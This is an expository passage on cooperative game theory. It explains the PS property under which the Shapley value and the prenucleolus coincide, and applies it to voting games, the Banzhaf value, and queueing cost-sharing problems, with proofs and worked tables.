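The two rules can differ widely when interactions involve more than two players, as in the retail forecaster example, but they sometimes still agree. The proof for games built from pairs used only the fact that every coalition has the same excess as its complement, and larger interactions sometimes cancel so that this remains true. Kar and colleagues found a condition on marginal contributions that holds in exactly the games where this happens, and used it to explain why the rules agree in some voting games and queueing problems.

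### The PS property

Choose a player i and divide the other players into two groups, S and R, either of which may be empty. A game has the PS property if what i adds to S plus what i adds to R is the same number cᵢ for every such division:

[v(S with i) − v(S)] + [v(R with i) − v(R)] = cᵢ.

The constant can differ from player to player. In Kar and colleagues' three-player example, player 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition and 2 to {2,3}, for a sum of 3. Player 1 also adds 3 to {2} and 0 to {3}, which again sum to 3. The constants for the three players are 3, 3 and 2.

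Every 2-additive game has the property. The sum of player i's contributions to S and R counts each link between i and another player once, because the other player is in either S or R. The constant is therefore twice player i's own weight plus the total weight of i's links.

### Both rules pay half the constant

**Theorem.** In a PS game, the Shapley value and the prenucleolus both pay each player cᵢ/2.

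*Proof.* We pair each order of arrival with its reverse. The players who arrive before i in one order arrive after i in the other, so if player i joins a group S in one order, i joins the group R of all the remaining players in the other. The two contributions add up to cᵢ, so their average is cᵢ/2. This holds for every pair, so player i's average contribution over all orders, which is the Shapley value, is also cᵢ/2.

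For the prenucleolus, start with the empty coalition and build up a coalition S by moving players into it one at a time. Follow the difference between the worth of the coalition and the worth of its complement. It starts at −v(N). When player i moves across, the coalition gains i's contribution to it and the complement loses i's contribution to the players who stay behind, so the difference rises by cᵢ. Hence

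v(S) − v(N − S) = −v(N) + Σ cᵢ, over the players i in S.

If each player receives cᵢ/2, the right-hand side equals the total paid to S minus the total paid to N − S. A coalition and its complement therefore differ in worth by exactly as much as they differ in pay, so they have the same excess. By the lemma on complements, this payoff vector is the prenucleolus. ∎

The proof also has a bargaining interpretation. Suppose the players split into two groups that negotiate as if each were a single player and share the gain from cooperating equally. Each way of splitting the players gives a different two-player problem. In most games no single payoff vector solves all of these problems, but in a PS game one does, and both rules select it.

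The constants are easy to find. With S empty, the definition gives

cᵢ = v(i) + v(N) − v(N without i),

so in a PS game a player's Shapley value is the average of its first and last possible contributions. With 30 players, finding all the payments this way takes only 61 worths. The formula also provides a quick way to rule the property out. Payments of cᵢ/2 must add up to v(N), so the constants must add up to 2v(N). For the three cities they would be 100, 120 and 130, which add up to 350 instead of 440, so the cities' game is not a PS game.

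### How many PS games there are

Let w be the game obtained from v by subtracting the members' Shapley payments from every coalition's worth. Then *v is a PS game if and only if every coalition has the same worth in w as its complement.* The theorem above proves one direction. For the other, suppose w(S) = w(N − S) for every S. Take a player i outside S, and let R be the other players outside S. When i joins S, the complement shrinks from R ∪ {i} to R. Since S and its complement have equal worths both before and after i joins, i's contribution to S in w is the negative of its contribution to R. The two contributions therefore sum to zero in w and to twice i's Shapley value in v.

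In this form, we specify a PS game by choosing one number for each way of splitting the players into two non-empty groups and one Shapley payment for each player. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such splits and n players, so the PS games form a linear space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1. A 2-additive game needs one number for each player and one for each pair, n(n + 1)/2 in all.

| Players | 2-additive games | PS games | All games |
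|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 31 |
| 10 | 55 | 521 | 1,023 |

With two players, every game is a PS game. With three, the 2-additive games and the PS games have the same dimension and one class contains the other, so they coincide. A PS game with interactions beyond pairs therefore needs at least four players. Kar and colleagues use a three-player example to show that not every PS game is a 2-game, but their example fails to be a 2-game only because some of its players have nonzero worth alone. Subtracting those stand-alone worths turns it into a 2-game.

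A different set of building blocks explains why a PS game that is not 2-additive needs at least four players. Each block is a game defined by a non-empty group T with an even number of members, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains an odd number of T's members and 0 otherwise. Because T is even, a coalition contains an odd number of its members exactly when the complement does, so the two earn the same. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such games, one for each T, and together with the additive games they generate all PS games. When T is a pair, the game is the commander game, which is 2-additive. The next even size is four, so PS games have one dimension beyond the 2-additive games with four players and five with five players.

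When there are many players, the space of PS games has about half as many dimensions as the space of all games, but a game drawn at random would still almost never be a PS game.

### Four firms with joint projects

We can build a PS game that is not 2-additive from the four firms of the previous section, whose Shapley values were 8, 6, 16 and 6. Suppose that any three firms can also carry out a joint project worth 4, and that all four together can carry out two such projects. Each trio's dividend is then 4. The four trios' dividends add up to 16, but the four firms together earn only 8 from the projects, so the whole group's dividend is 8 − 16 = −8.

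The whole group now earns 36 + 8 = 44. Projects treat the firms alike, so each firm's Shapley value rises by 2, to 10, 8, 18 and 8. Firm 4's contributions show that the game has the PS property for that firm:

| Firm 4 joins | and adds | Firm 4 joins | and adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | {1,2,3} | 14 | 16 |
| {1} | 2 | {2,3} | 14 | 16 |
| {2} | 0 | {1,3} | 16 | 16 |
| {3} | 12 | {1,2} | 4 | 16 |

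The other firms' contributions also have constant sums, of 20, 16 and 36, so the prenucleolus is also (10, 8, 18, 8). For example, firm 4 alone is worth 2 and receives 8, while the other three together are worth 30 and receive 36, so both coalitions have an excess of −6.

Whether the two rules agree depends on the number of projects. If the four firms could carry out one project for each of the four possible trios, they would earn 16 from projects instead of 8, and the Shapley value would be (12, 10, 20, 10). Firm 4 alone would have the largest excess, −8, and firm 1 alone would have the next largest, −9. A single coalition smaller than N is never balanced, so the two rules would disagree.

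A four-player game is a PS game exactly when all four trios have the same dividend t and the whole group has dividend −2t. The dividends of single players and pairs can take any value. At the Shapley value, the trios' dividends make a single player's excess t higher than the excess of the coalition of the other three. The whole group's dividend, d, adds d/2 to this difference, so the two excesses are equal when d = −2t. Deng and Papadimitriou's four-player game of triples meets neither condition, since its trios have unequal dividends and the whole group's dividend is zero.

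### Convexity and the core

A PS game need not be convex, as Kar and colleagues' three-player example shows, and a convex game need not be a PS game. They show the second point with a game in which single players are worth 0, {1,2} and {1,3} are worth ½, {2,3} is worth 1 and the whole group is worth 3. Player 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 2 to {2,3}, for a sum of 2, but adds ½ to {2} and ½ to {3}, for a sum of 1. The Shapley value of this game is (5/6, 13/12, 13/12), while the prenucleolus gives each player 1.

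The core of a PS game is empty if some coalition and its complement earn more separately than together. Otherwise, the core contains the Shapley value. This extends Deng and Papadimitriou's result on negative cuts to interactions among any number of players, because their result depends only on complementary coalitions having equal excesses.

In a constant-sum game, a coalition and its complement always earn v(N) between them, so joining the two never produces a gain. If a constant-sum game is also a PS game, each coalition receives exactly its own worth, so the game is additive. Kar and colleagues note this for zero-sum games. The three-player majority game is constant-sum but not additive, so it is not a PS game.

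### Why so many rules agree at once

In PS games, several other rules agree with these two. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every coalition of the other players equally, so S and R have the same weight and player i again receives cᵢ/2.

The antidual of a game gives a more general explanation. Oishi and Nakayama introduced the antidual in 2009, and Dietzenbacher and Yanovskaya (2020) use it in *Antiduality in exact partition games*. In the antidual, a coalition S is worth v(N − S) − v(N), which is minus the amount that S adds when it joins everyone else. If we also reverse the sign of every payment, the excess of S in the antidual equals the excess of N − S in the original game, so the two games have the same list of excesses. Therefore x is in the core of the original game exactly when −x is in the core of the antidual, and the same holds for the prenucleolus. Each player also has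 the same marginal contributions with their signs reversed, so the Shapley value changes sign too.

For most games, the antidual is a quite different game. For a PS game, it is the original game minus the additive game in which player i is worth cᵢ. This follows directly from the formula for v(S) − v(N − S) in the proof above. A rule φ that reverses its payments in the antidual, and that also adjusts correctly when we subtract an additive game, must therefore satisfy

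−φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(v) − cᵢ,

which leaves only φᵢ(v) = cᵢ/2. The same reasoning extends the symmetry of the core from 2-additive games to all PS games: if x is a core division, so is the vector that pays each player cᵢ − xᵢ. A rule that respects this reflection must choose the one point that does not move, which is the Shapley value. If the core is non-empty, its centre of gravity is that point as well.

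*Understanding the coincidence of allocation rules* (González-Díaz and Sánchez-Rodríguez, 2014) bases a general account of agreement on this idea. It defines a property of allocation rules called reverse symmetry, shows that most classic rules satisfy it, and identifies classes of games on which all rules with certain basic properties must coincide. On this account, we learn little about the Shapley value or the prenucleolus from their agreement in a PS game, because the argument uses neither arrival orders nor the ranking of complaints.

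Reflection alone does not guarantee agreement with the Shapley value. *Self-antidual extensions and subsolutions* (Dietzenbacher and Yanovskaya, 2021) lists the core, the Shapley value, the prenucleolus and the Dutta–Ray solution among the solutions that reverse their payments in the antidual. For convex games, the Dutta–Ray solution selects the most equal division in the core. When we subtract an additive game, its payments need not change by the amounts subtracted. Suppose two players are worth 2 and 0 alone and 4 together. The Dutta–Ray solution gives each of them 2, while the Shapley value and the prenucleolus are both (3, 1). Equal division also gives each player 2, for the same reason.

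Kikuta (2005), in *A Note on Twisted Dual Games*, combined the two requirements into a single property, twisted duality. Some bankruptcy rules give the same result whether they divide the available money or the creditors' losses, and twisted duality extends this property to games. The Shapley value and the prenucleolus satisfy it, as does the "reasonable set", which contains the efficient divisions that give each player an amount between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. In a PS game those two contributions add up to cᵢ, so the Shapley value is halfway between them. For example, Firm 4 adds between 0 and 16 and receives 8.

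Kikuta also showed that, among rules that give a single payoff vector, the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies twisted duality and Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency. If we replace their reduced game with Davis and Maschler's and also require that payments scale with the game, the only such rule is the prenucleolus. Both rules satisfy twisted duality, which by itself determines the payments in a PS game, so they agree there despite their different reduced games.

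### When agreement requires the PS property

The Shapley value and the prenucleolus can agree on a game that is not a PS game. Symmetric games are the simplest examples, and others come from combining games played by separate groups. González-Díaz and Sánchez-Rodríguez showed that the nucleolus is additive for games that are orthogonal in their sense, such as convex games played by separate groups of players. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 if all three cooperate, and players 4 and 5 independently earn 1 if they both do. The Shapley value and the prenucleolus both give (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½), but the combined game is neither symmetric nor a PS game.

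Adding one PS game to another never makes the rules disagree, because the sum is also a PS game. But if v is not a PS game, we can always find a PS game that makes the rules disagree when added to v, even if they agree on v itself. After we subtract the Shapley payments from v, some coalition S is worth more than its complement N − S. We add to v a large multiple of the game in which S and N − S are each worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. This is a PS game in which every player's Shapley value is zero, so the sum has the same Shapley payments as v. After we subtract those payments from the sum, S alone has the highest worth, so the rules disagree. Therefore, any linear space that contains all the PS games and at least one other game includes games on which the rules disagree.

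The PS property is also necessary, with one small exception, for classes of games defined by the size of their interactions. A linear space generated by unanimity games is anonymous if renaming the players of any game in the space gives another game in the space. If an anonymous space of this kind contains the unanimity game on one group of size k, it contains the unanimity games on all groups of that size. Its games can therefore have nonzero dividends only for groups of certain sizes.

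If it allows groups of three among four players, it contains the game u₁₂₃ + u₁₂₄, whose Shapley value is (⅔, ⅔, ⅓, ⅓). At this allocation, the coalitions {3} and {4} have the largest excess, −⅓. They do not form a balanced collection because they leave out players 1 and 2. The Shapley value therefore differs from the prenucleolus, which gives each player ½.

The same construction works for every group size k from 3 to n − 1. We take two groups that share all but one member each. Each unshared player alone has an excess of −1/k, while each full group has a lower excess of −(k − 1)/k. The shared players therefore have no coalition near the top of the list to balance the two unshared players. At k = 2 the two excesses are equal, so each full group joins the top of the list and forms a partition with the player it leaves out, which removes the obstacle.

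This leaves the unanimity game on the whole group, u_N. If the space also includes the unanimity games on pairs, it contains u₁₂ + u_N. The rules disagree on this game when there are at least three players, because the single-player coalitions of players other than 1 and 2 then have the largest excess. If the space includes only the unanimity games on single players and on the whole group, every game in it is a multiple of u_N plus an additive game, and the rules agree by symmetry and covariance. This second space is the exception, since u_N is not a PS game when there are three or more players.

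In every other case, the rules agree throughout the space only if all its games are PS games, which limits dividends to single players and pairs. The largest such space consists of all 2-additive games. With four or more players, the PS games form a larger anonymous space on which the rules always agree, but no set of unanimity games generates it. In this larger space, trios can have nonzero dividends only if they all have the same dividend and the whole group's dividend offsets theirs in the right proportion, as it did with the four firms' projects. The description of an applied problem usually shows any pairwise structure, but finding a cancellation of this kind requires adding up contributions.

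## Voting games

In a voting game, every marginal contribution is either 0 or 1, so the PS property is easy to check. Very few voting games have this property, but the Shapley value and the prenucleolus also agree on many voting games without it.

### Swings and the Shapley–Shubik index

A simple game is a TU game in which each coalition either wins and is worth 1, or loses and is worth 0. The grand coalition wins, and adding players to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Political scientists use these games to describe parliaments, councils and committees.

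A losing coalition is a swing for player i if it wins once i joins. In the three-player majority game, the swings for player 1 are {2} and {3}. The empty coalition is not a swing because player 1 can't win alone, and {2,3} is not a swing because it already wins without player 1.

In each order of arrival, exactly one player, called the pivotal player, turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's Shapley value is the share of orders in which that player is pivotal. In voting games, this value is called the Shapley–Shubik index, after a 1954 article by Shapley and Martin Shubik. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) describes the index this way and treats both it and the Banzhaf index as standard measures of voting power.

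The nucleolus has been used in this field for almost as long. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (Kurz, Napel and Nohn, 2013) reports that Bezalel Peleg applied it to weighted majority games before Schmeidler's article defining it appeared in print.

### Which voting games have the PS property

**Theorem.** A simple game is a PS game if and only if it has one of these forms, with all other players irrelevant to the outcome: one player is a dictator, two players can each win alone, or two players win only if both agree.

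Kar and colleagues proved this in their 2005 working paper. The argument starts from the possible values of the constants cᵢ.

*Proof.* In a simple PS game, cᵢ is the sum of two contributions that are each 0 or 1, so it is 0, 1 or 2. Each player's Shapley value is cᵢ/2, and these values add up to 1, so the constants add up to 2. Therefore either one player has the constant 2 or two players each have the constant 1, and everyone else has the constant 0.

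A player with the constant 0 never adds anything, because contributions in a simple game can't be negative. So only players with positive constants affect the outcome. If there is only one, that player is a dictator. If there are two, i and j, then player i adds v(i) to the empty coalition and 1 − v(j) to the coalition of everyone else. These contributions add up to 1, so v(i) = v(j), which means that either both players can win alone or neither can.

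Conversely, the three forms are the games uᵢ, uᵢ + uⱼ − uᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ. All are 2-additive, so all are PS games. ∎

With n players, there are n possible dictators, who give one game each, and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which give two games each. The total is n² games, so only 25 voting rules for a five-player committee have the PS property.

When two players can each win alone, both rules give them ½ each. Each then has an excess of ½, so the core is empty. The nucleolus does not exist, because it would have to give each player their stand-alone worth of 1. *Approximating power by weights* (2018) notes that the original definition of the nucleolus does not apply to games where more than one player can win alone.

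### Three voters

There are 18 simple games with three players. Nine are PS games, and another three are symmetric games, which require one, two or three votes to win. The two rules agree on these twelve games and disagree on the other six, which come in two types.

In one type of three-player voting game, player 1 wins alone and players 2 and 3 win together. Player 1 is pivotal when arriving first or second, which happens in four of the six orders, so the Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). For the prenucleolus, the excess of {1} is 1 − x₁ and the excess of {2,3} is 1 − x₂ − x₃ = x₁. The larger of the two is minimized when x₁ = 1/2. The excesses of {1,2} and {1,3} are then x₃ and x₂, so players 2 and 3 must share the other half equally, and the prenucleolus is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The nucleolus must give player 1 at least 1, the worth of {1}, so it is (1, 0, 0).

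Kar and colleagues print the Shapley value of this game as (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which adds up to 4/3. This is a misprint, but their conclusion that the rules disagree still holds.

In the other type, player 1 needs the support of either player 2 or player 3. This is the glove game with the players renumbered. A coalition wins in one type exactly when its complement loses in the other, so the player who is pivotal in an order of arrival in one game is pivotal in the reverse order in the other. The Shapley value is therefore the same in both types. The prenucleolus gives player 1 ½ in the first type but 1 in the second, where players 2 and 3 cannot win together.

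So for three-player simple games that are not symmetric, the PS property is necessary for agreement as well as sufficient.

### Four voters who agree without the PS property

With four players, the PS property is no longer necessary. Kar and colleagues give an example in which {1,2} and every coalition of three or more players win, and all other coalitions lose. This isn't a PS game because player 1 adds 0 to both the empty coalition and {2,3,4}, for a sum of 0, but adds 1 to each of {2} and {3,4}, for a sum of 2.

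Player 3 is pivotal only when arriving third, after player 4 and one of players 1 and 2. This happens in 4 of the 24 orders, and the same is true of player 4 with the roles exchanged. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so the Shapley value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). The excesses at these payments are:

| Excess | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| 1/6 | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} |
| −1/6 | {3}, {4} |
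| −1/3 | {1}, {2}, {3,4} |
| −1/2 | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} |

We now apply Kohlberg's criterion. Each player belongs to exactly two of the three coalitions in the first row, so weights of ½ balance them. The second row completes the set of all four three-player coalitions, and weights of ⅓ balance that set. Every coalition in the later rows forms a partition with its complement, which is in the same row or an earlier one. The union of balanced collections is balanced, so the list meets the criterion at every step. The prenucleolus is therefore also (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6).

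We could not have shown this with the lemma on complements, since {1,2} has an excess of 1/3 and {3,4} has an excess of −1/3. The result holds because reducing one of the largest complaints increases another. For example, to reduce the complaint of {1,2}, we must take money from players 3 and 4, which increases the complaint of {1,3,4} or {2,3,4}.

The division is unstable here even though the methods agree on it. No player belongs to every winning coalition, so the core is empty. Players 1 and 2 together receive only ⅔ of the prize, although they could win all of it by themselves.

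### Changing the number of votes needed

The same game arises when players 1 and 2 have two votes each, players 3 and 4 have one vote each, and a proposal needs four of the six votes. If we keep the votes fixed and change the number needed, the rules move in and out of agreement:

| Votes needed | Shapley value | Prenucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
| 2 | (5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
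| 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| 4 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| 5 | (5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) |
| 6 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |

None of these six games is a PS game. When five votes are needed, players 1 and 2 can each block any proposal. *The power of the largest player* (2018) states the general rule that, in such cases, the nucleolus divides everything equally among the players with a veto and gives the others nothing. The Shapley value still gives players 3 and 4 something, because no proposal can pass without at least one of them.

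When three or four votes are needed, both rules match the players' shares of the votes. Kurz, Napel and Nohn establish a sufficient condition for the nucleolus to equal those shares, but the Shapley value can still differ. Suppose player 1 has two votes, players 2, 3 and 4 have one each, and three votes are needed. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) reports that the nucleolus is (2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5), which matches the vote shares. Player 1 is pivotal when arriving second or third, so the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

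For small numbers of players, we can check every simple game:

| Players | Simple games | PS games | Games on which the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 166 | 16 | 62 |

The rules agree on 46 four-player games that lack the PS property. Four of these are symmetric, and twelve are symmetric three-player games with an irrelevant fourth player. The other 30 include Kar and colleagues' example and the game in which a coalition wins if it contains {1,2} or {3,4}. This last game isn't symmetric, because {1,2} wins and {1,3} loses. But for any two players, we can rename the players in a way that swaps those two and leaves the game unchanged, so both rules must give each player ¼.

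In another of the 30 games, the winning coalitions are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and every coalition of three or more players. The players are not all in the same position, and both rules give (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6).

Agreement is much more common among small voting games than among games with worths drawn at random. Coalitions in a voting game have only two possible worths, so many of them have equal excesses, and Kohlberg's criterion requires such ties.

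### Building agreeing games from balanced collections

We can also use a balanced collection to construct a game on which the rules agree. Chang and Tseng do this with the games described earlier, in which the coalitions in a collection are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. They call these simple games, but the grand coalition is worth 0 in the games they use, so those games are not voting games in the sense above. *Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games* (2018) notes that some definitions of a simple game do not require a winning coalition to keep winning when it gains members.

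If the collection is balanced, Kohlberg's criterion implies that the prenucleolus gives every player zero. It then agrees with the Shapley value exactly when the Shapley value is also zero for everyone. With four players, the weight test described earlier assigns 2 points to each single player in the collection, 1 to each pair and 2 to each trio. The points of the coalitions containing a player must add up to the same total for every player.

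The collection {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} passes this test. Player 1 gets 2 points from {1}, and players 2, 3 and 4 each get 1 point from each of their two pairs. The game lacks the PS property, since {1} is worth 1 and {2,3,4} is worth 0, but both rules give every player zero.

We can generate a cone of agreeing games by adding a second collection that contains the first, such as the collection above together with the four trios. Each player belongs to three trios, so the larger collection is also balanced. Suppose we multiply the first game by any positive number a and the second by any positive number b, then add them. In the sum, the coalitions in the first collection are worth a + b, the trios are worth b and all others are worth 0. The coalitions at or above each level form one of the two balanced collections or the full list, so the rules agree for every choice of a and b. Adding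 an additive game then gives agreeing games with any payments.

The construction can fail if neither collection contains the other. Exchanging players 1 and 2 gives the collection {2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {3,4}, which also passes the test. But {3,4} belongs to both collections, so it is worth 2 in the sum of the two games, while every other coalition is worth at most 1. Because {3,4} alone has the highest worth, the rules disagree.

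Chang and Tseng used their games to generate cones they call SP regions. Even with three players, these regions do not contain all agreeing games, so Chang and Tseng introduced larger regions, called ST regions.

Kar and colleagues' voting game shows why a construction that adds nested collections can miss games with more players. After we subtract the Shapley payments, the coalitions with the highest worth are {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. They are balanced, but they give players 1 and 2 only 3 points each and players 3 and 4 get 4 points each. The game built from this collection alone has the Shapley value (−1/12, −1/12, 1/12, 1/12). Adding the coalitions in the second row of the excess table reverses the signs, and adding the third row reverses them again. The excess falls by 1/6, then 1/3, then 1/6 between these rows and the next, so the three contributions to player 1's Shapley value cancel:

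−(1/12)(1/6) + (1/12)(1/3) − (1/12)(1/6) = 0.

Agreement on this game therefore depends on the size of the gaps between excesses as well as on the ranking of the coalitions.

### The Banzhaf value

John Banzhaf proposed another measure of voting power in 1965, which Guillermo Owen later extended to all TU games. The Banzhaf value is player i's average marginal contribution when every coalition of the other players is equally likely:

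Bzᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

In a simple game, player i's Banzhaf value is the probability that i decides the outcome if each of the other players votes for or against by tossing a fair coin. The Shapley value instead makes each size of coalition equally likely, so it gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions.

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) uses the Banzhaf index to study the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors. It cites work by Dennis Leech showing that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence when a few members have many votes and many others have few. This argument is about how well an index fits observed behaviour, and it matters only in games where the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices differ.

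In a PS game, the Banzhaf and Shapley values both give player i cᵢ/2. So does any weighted average of the player's marginal contributions in which each coalition of other players has the same weight as the coalition of the remaining other players. For example, a rule can average only the player's contributions to the empty coalition and to the coalition of all other players. Every two-player game is a PS game, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values agree on all two-player games, as Feys notes.

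In other games, the Banzhaf payments may not even add up to v(N). In the three-player unanimity game, for example, each player gets ¼, so the payments total only ¾.

With three or four players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree if and only if the game is a PS game. In the four-player case, the Shapley value gives each member of a trio 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 more of the trio's dividend than the Banzhaf value does, and gives each player 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 more of the grand coalition's dividend d. The two values agree if and only if these differences cancel for every player. The dividends of the trios containing a player must then have the same sum for all four players, so all four trios have the same dividend t. Each player belongs to three trios, so 3t/12 + d/8 = 0, or d = −2t, which is the condition for a four-player PS game.

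With five players, the equivalence fails. The two values agree when the 31 worths satisfy five independent linear equations, so the games on which they agree form a space of dimension 26. The PS games form a space of dimension 20, so the two values also agree on some games outside that class.

In Kar and colleagues' voting game, player 1 turns four of the eight coalitions of the other players from losing to winning by joining them, and player 3 turns two. The Banzhaf value is therefore (1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which adds up to 3/2. Many studies of voting rescale the Banzhaf payments to add up to 1. Here, rescaling gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6), the same as the Shapley value and the prenucleolus.

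Rescaling the Banzhaf value to add up to 1 does not always give the Shapley value. When player 1 wins alone and players 2 and 3 win together, the Banzhaf value is (3/4, 1/4, 1/4), which rescales to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), while the Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). In the four-player game that needs five votes, the Banzhaf value is (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8). This already adds up to 1, so rescaling leaves it unchanged, but the Shapley value is (5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12).

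## Queues and appointments

The pairwise structure that guarantees agreement with the Shapley value is rare in voting games but arises naturally in queues. Whatever the order of service, one member of each pair waits while the server deals with the other, and the total waiting cost is the sum of the costs of these delays.

### One server and three customers

Suppose n customers each need one period with a server who handles one customer at a time. Customer i loses θᵢ for each period of waiting, so the k-th place in the queue costs that customer (k − 1)θᵢ. Solving a queueing problem means choosing an order of service and money transfers that add up to zero. A customer's charge is their waiting cost minus the transfer they receive.

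The total waiting cost is lowest when customers are served in descending order of waiting cost per period. If someone stands directly ahead of a customer with a higher waiting cost, swapping the two saves the difference. With waiting costs of 6, 4 and 1 per period, customer 1 goes first and loses nothing, customer 2 waits one period and loses 4, and customer 3 waits two periods and loses 2. The total is 6, and the transfers determine how the customers share it.

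To treat this as a cooperative game, we need to know what each coalition would lose by itself. Because there is only one server, that loss depends on where the other customers are in the queue.

### Going first and going last

Maniquet (2003), in *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems*, studied the game in which a coalition goes ahead of everyone else. A single customer then never waits. In a larger coalition, the member in k-th place waits for k − 1 others who are at least as impatient, so in each of those pairs the smaller waiting cost counts once. The coalition's cost is therefore

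c(S) = Σ min(θᵢ, θⱼ), over all pairs in S.

In 2006, Youngsub Chun made the opposite assumption, that a coalition goes after everyone else. The member in k-th place among s members now waits for n − s outsiders and k − 1 fellow members. That is n − 1 periods, less one for each of the s − k members further back. Those members are no more impatient, so each pair saves the larger of its two waiting costs:

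c(S) = (n − 1) Σ θᵢ − Σ max(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the members of S and the second over its pairs.

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if it goes first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cost if it goes last | 12 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Both formulas contain only terms for single customers and pairs, so both games are 2-additive. The Shapley value is therefore also the prenucleolus in each game, and we find it by splitting each pair's term equally between the two customers. In Maniquet's game, customers 1 and 2 pay (4 + 1)/2 = 2½ each, and customer 3 pays (1 + 1)/2 = 1. In Chun's game, customer 1 pays 12 − 3 − 3 = 6, customer 2 pays 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, and customer 3 pays 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, so customer 3 makes a profit.

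Subtracting these charges from the customers' waiting costs gives the transfers:

| Customer | Waiting cost | Charge, going first | Transfer | Charge, going last | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2½ | −2½ | 6 | −6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2½ | 1½ | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 5 |

The transfers also follow from a rule for pairs. Under the minimal transfer rule, which corresponds to Maniquet's game, the customer ahead pays the customer behind half of that customer's waiting cost per period. Under the maximal transfer rule, which corresponds to Chun's game, the customer ahead pays half of their own waiting cost per period. For example, customer 1 pays 2 to one of the other customers and ½ to the other under the minimal rule, and 3 to each under the maximal rule.

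The Shapley value and the prenucleolus agree in both games, but the two games give different divisions. Whoever divides the cost of this queue therefore has to decide what a coalition could expect without the others, but not which of the two solutions to use. That decision changes customer 1's charge by 3½, which is more than the whole charge under the minimal rule.

### The minimal transfer rule as the nucleolus

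Maniquet derived the minimal transfer rule from the Shapley value, and Chun and Hokari later proved that the nucleolus gives the same rule. They first had to deal with a problem of signs. If we write costs as negative worths, each customer in Maniquet's game is worth 0 alone, but all three together are worth −6. No division of −6 gives everyone at least 0, so the nucleolus does not exist for the game in this form.

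Chun and Hokari therefore reversed the signs and treated the costs themselves as worths. The prenucleolus stays the same here because, at the Shapley value, each coalition has the same excess as its complement under either sign. In most games the reversal could change the prenucleolus, because it turns the largest excesses into the smallest. After the reversal, the prenucleolus is also the nucleolus. Chun's game needs no reversal, because it is already convex when written as negative costs. Chun and Hokari noted that the Shapley value and the nucleolus agree there too, once we subtract the customers' stand-alone costs.

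With the signs reversed, a division is in the core if every coalition pays *at least* what it would lose by going first. The core is large, since customers 1 and 2 can each pay anything from 0 to 5, and customer 3 anything from 0 to 2. It includes the division without transfers, (0, 4, 2), so core membership alone can't justify compensating those who wait.

Chun and Hokari compared the minimal transfer rule with three other ways of sharing the cost:

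- Serial cost sharing gives the same charges, as Hervé Moulin had observed for the related problem of scheduling jobs of different lengths. First suppose that all three customers have the lowest waiting cost, 1. The queue then costs 3, or 1 each. Raising customers 1 and 2 to 4 adds 3, which those two share equally, for a charge of 2½ each. Raising customer 1 to 6 adds nothing, because customer 1 never waits.
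- The τ-value also agrees. Each customer's cost is 0 alone, and joining the others last adds the sum of the customer's pair costs, which is 5, 5 and 2 here. The τ-value takes the efficient point on the line between these two vectors, and that point is halfway along it.
- The Dutta–Ray solution, which chooses the most equal division in the core, does not agree. In our example it charges everyone 2. In Chun and Hokari's example, with waiting costs of 6, 5 and 1, it charges (2½, 2½, 2), while the Shapley value is (3, 3, 1).

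The maximal transfer rule also has a serial version, which starts from the highest waiting cost and works down. If all three customers had a waiting cost of 6, the queue would cost 18, or 6 each. Lowering the waiting costs of customers 2 and 3 to 4 saves 6, which they share equally, so each is charged 3. Lowering customer 3's waiting cost to 1 saves another 6, because customer 3 waits two periods. Customer 3 receives all of this saving, and their charge falls to −3.

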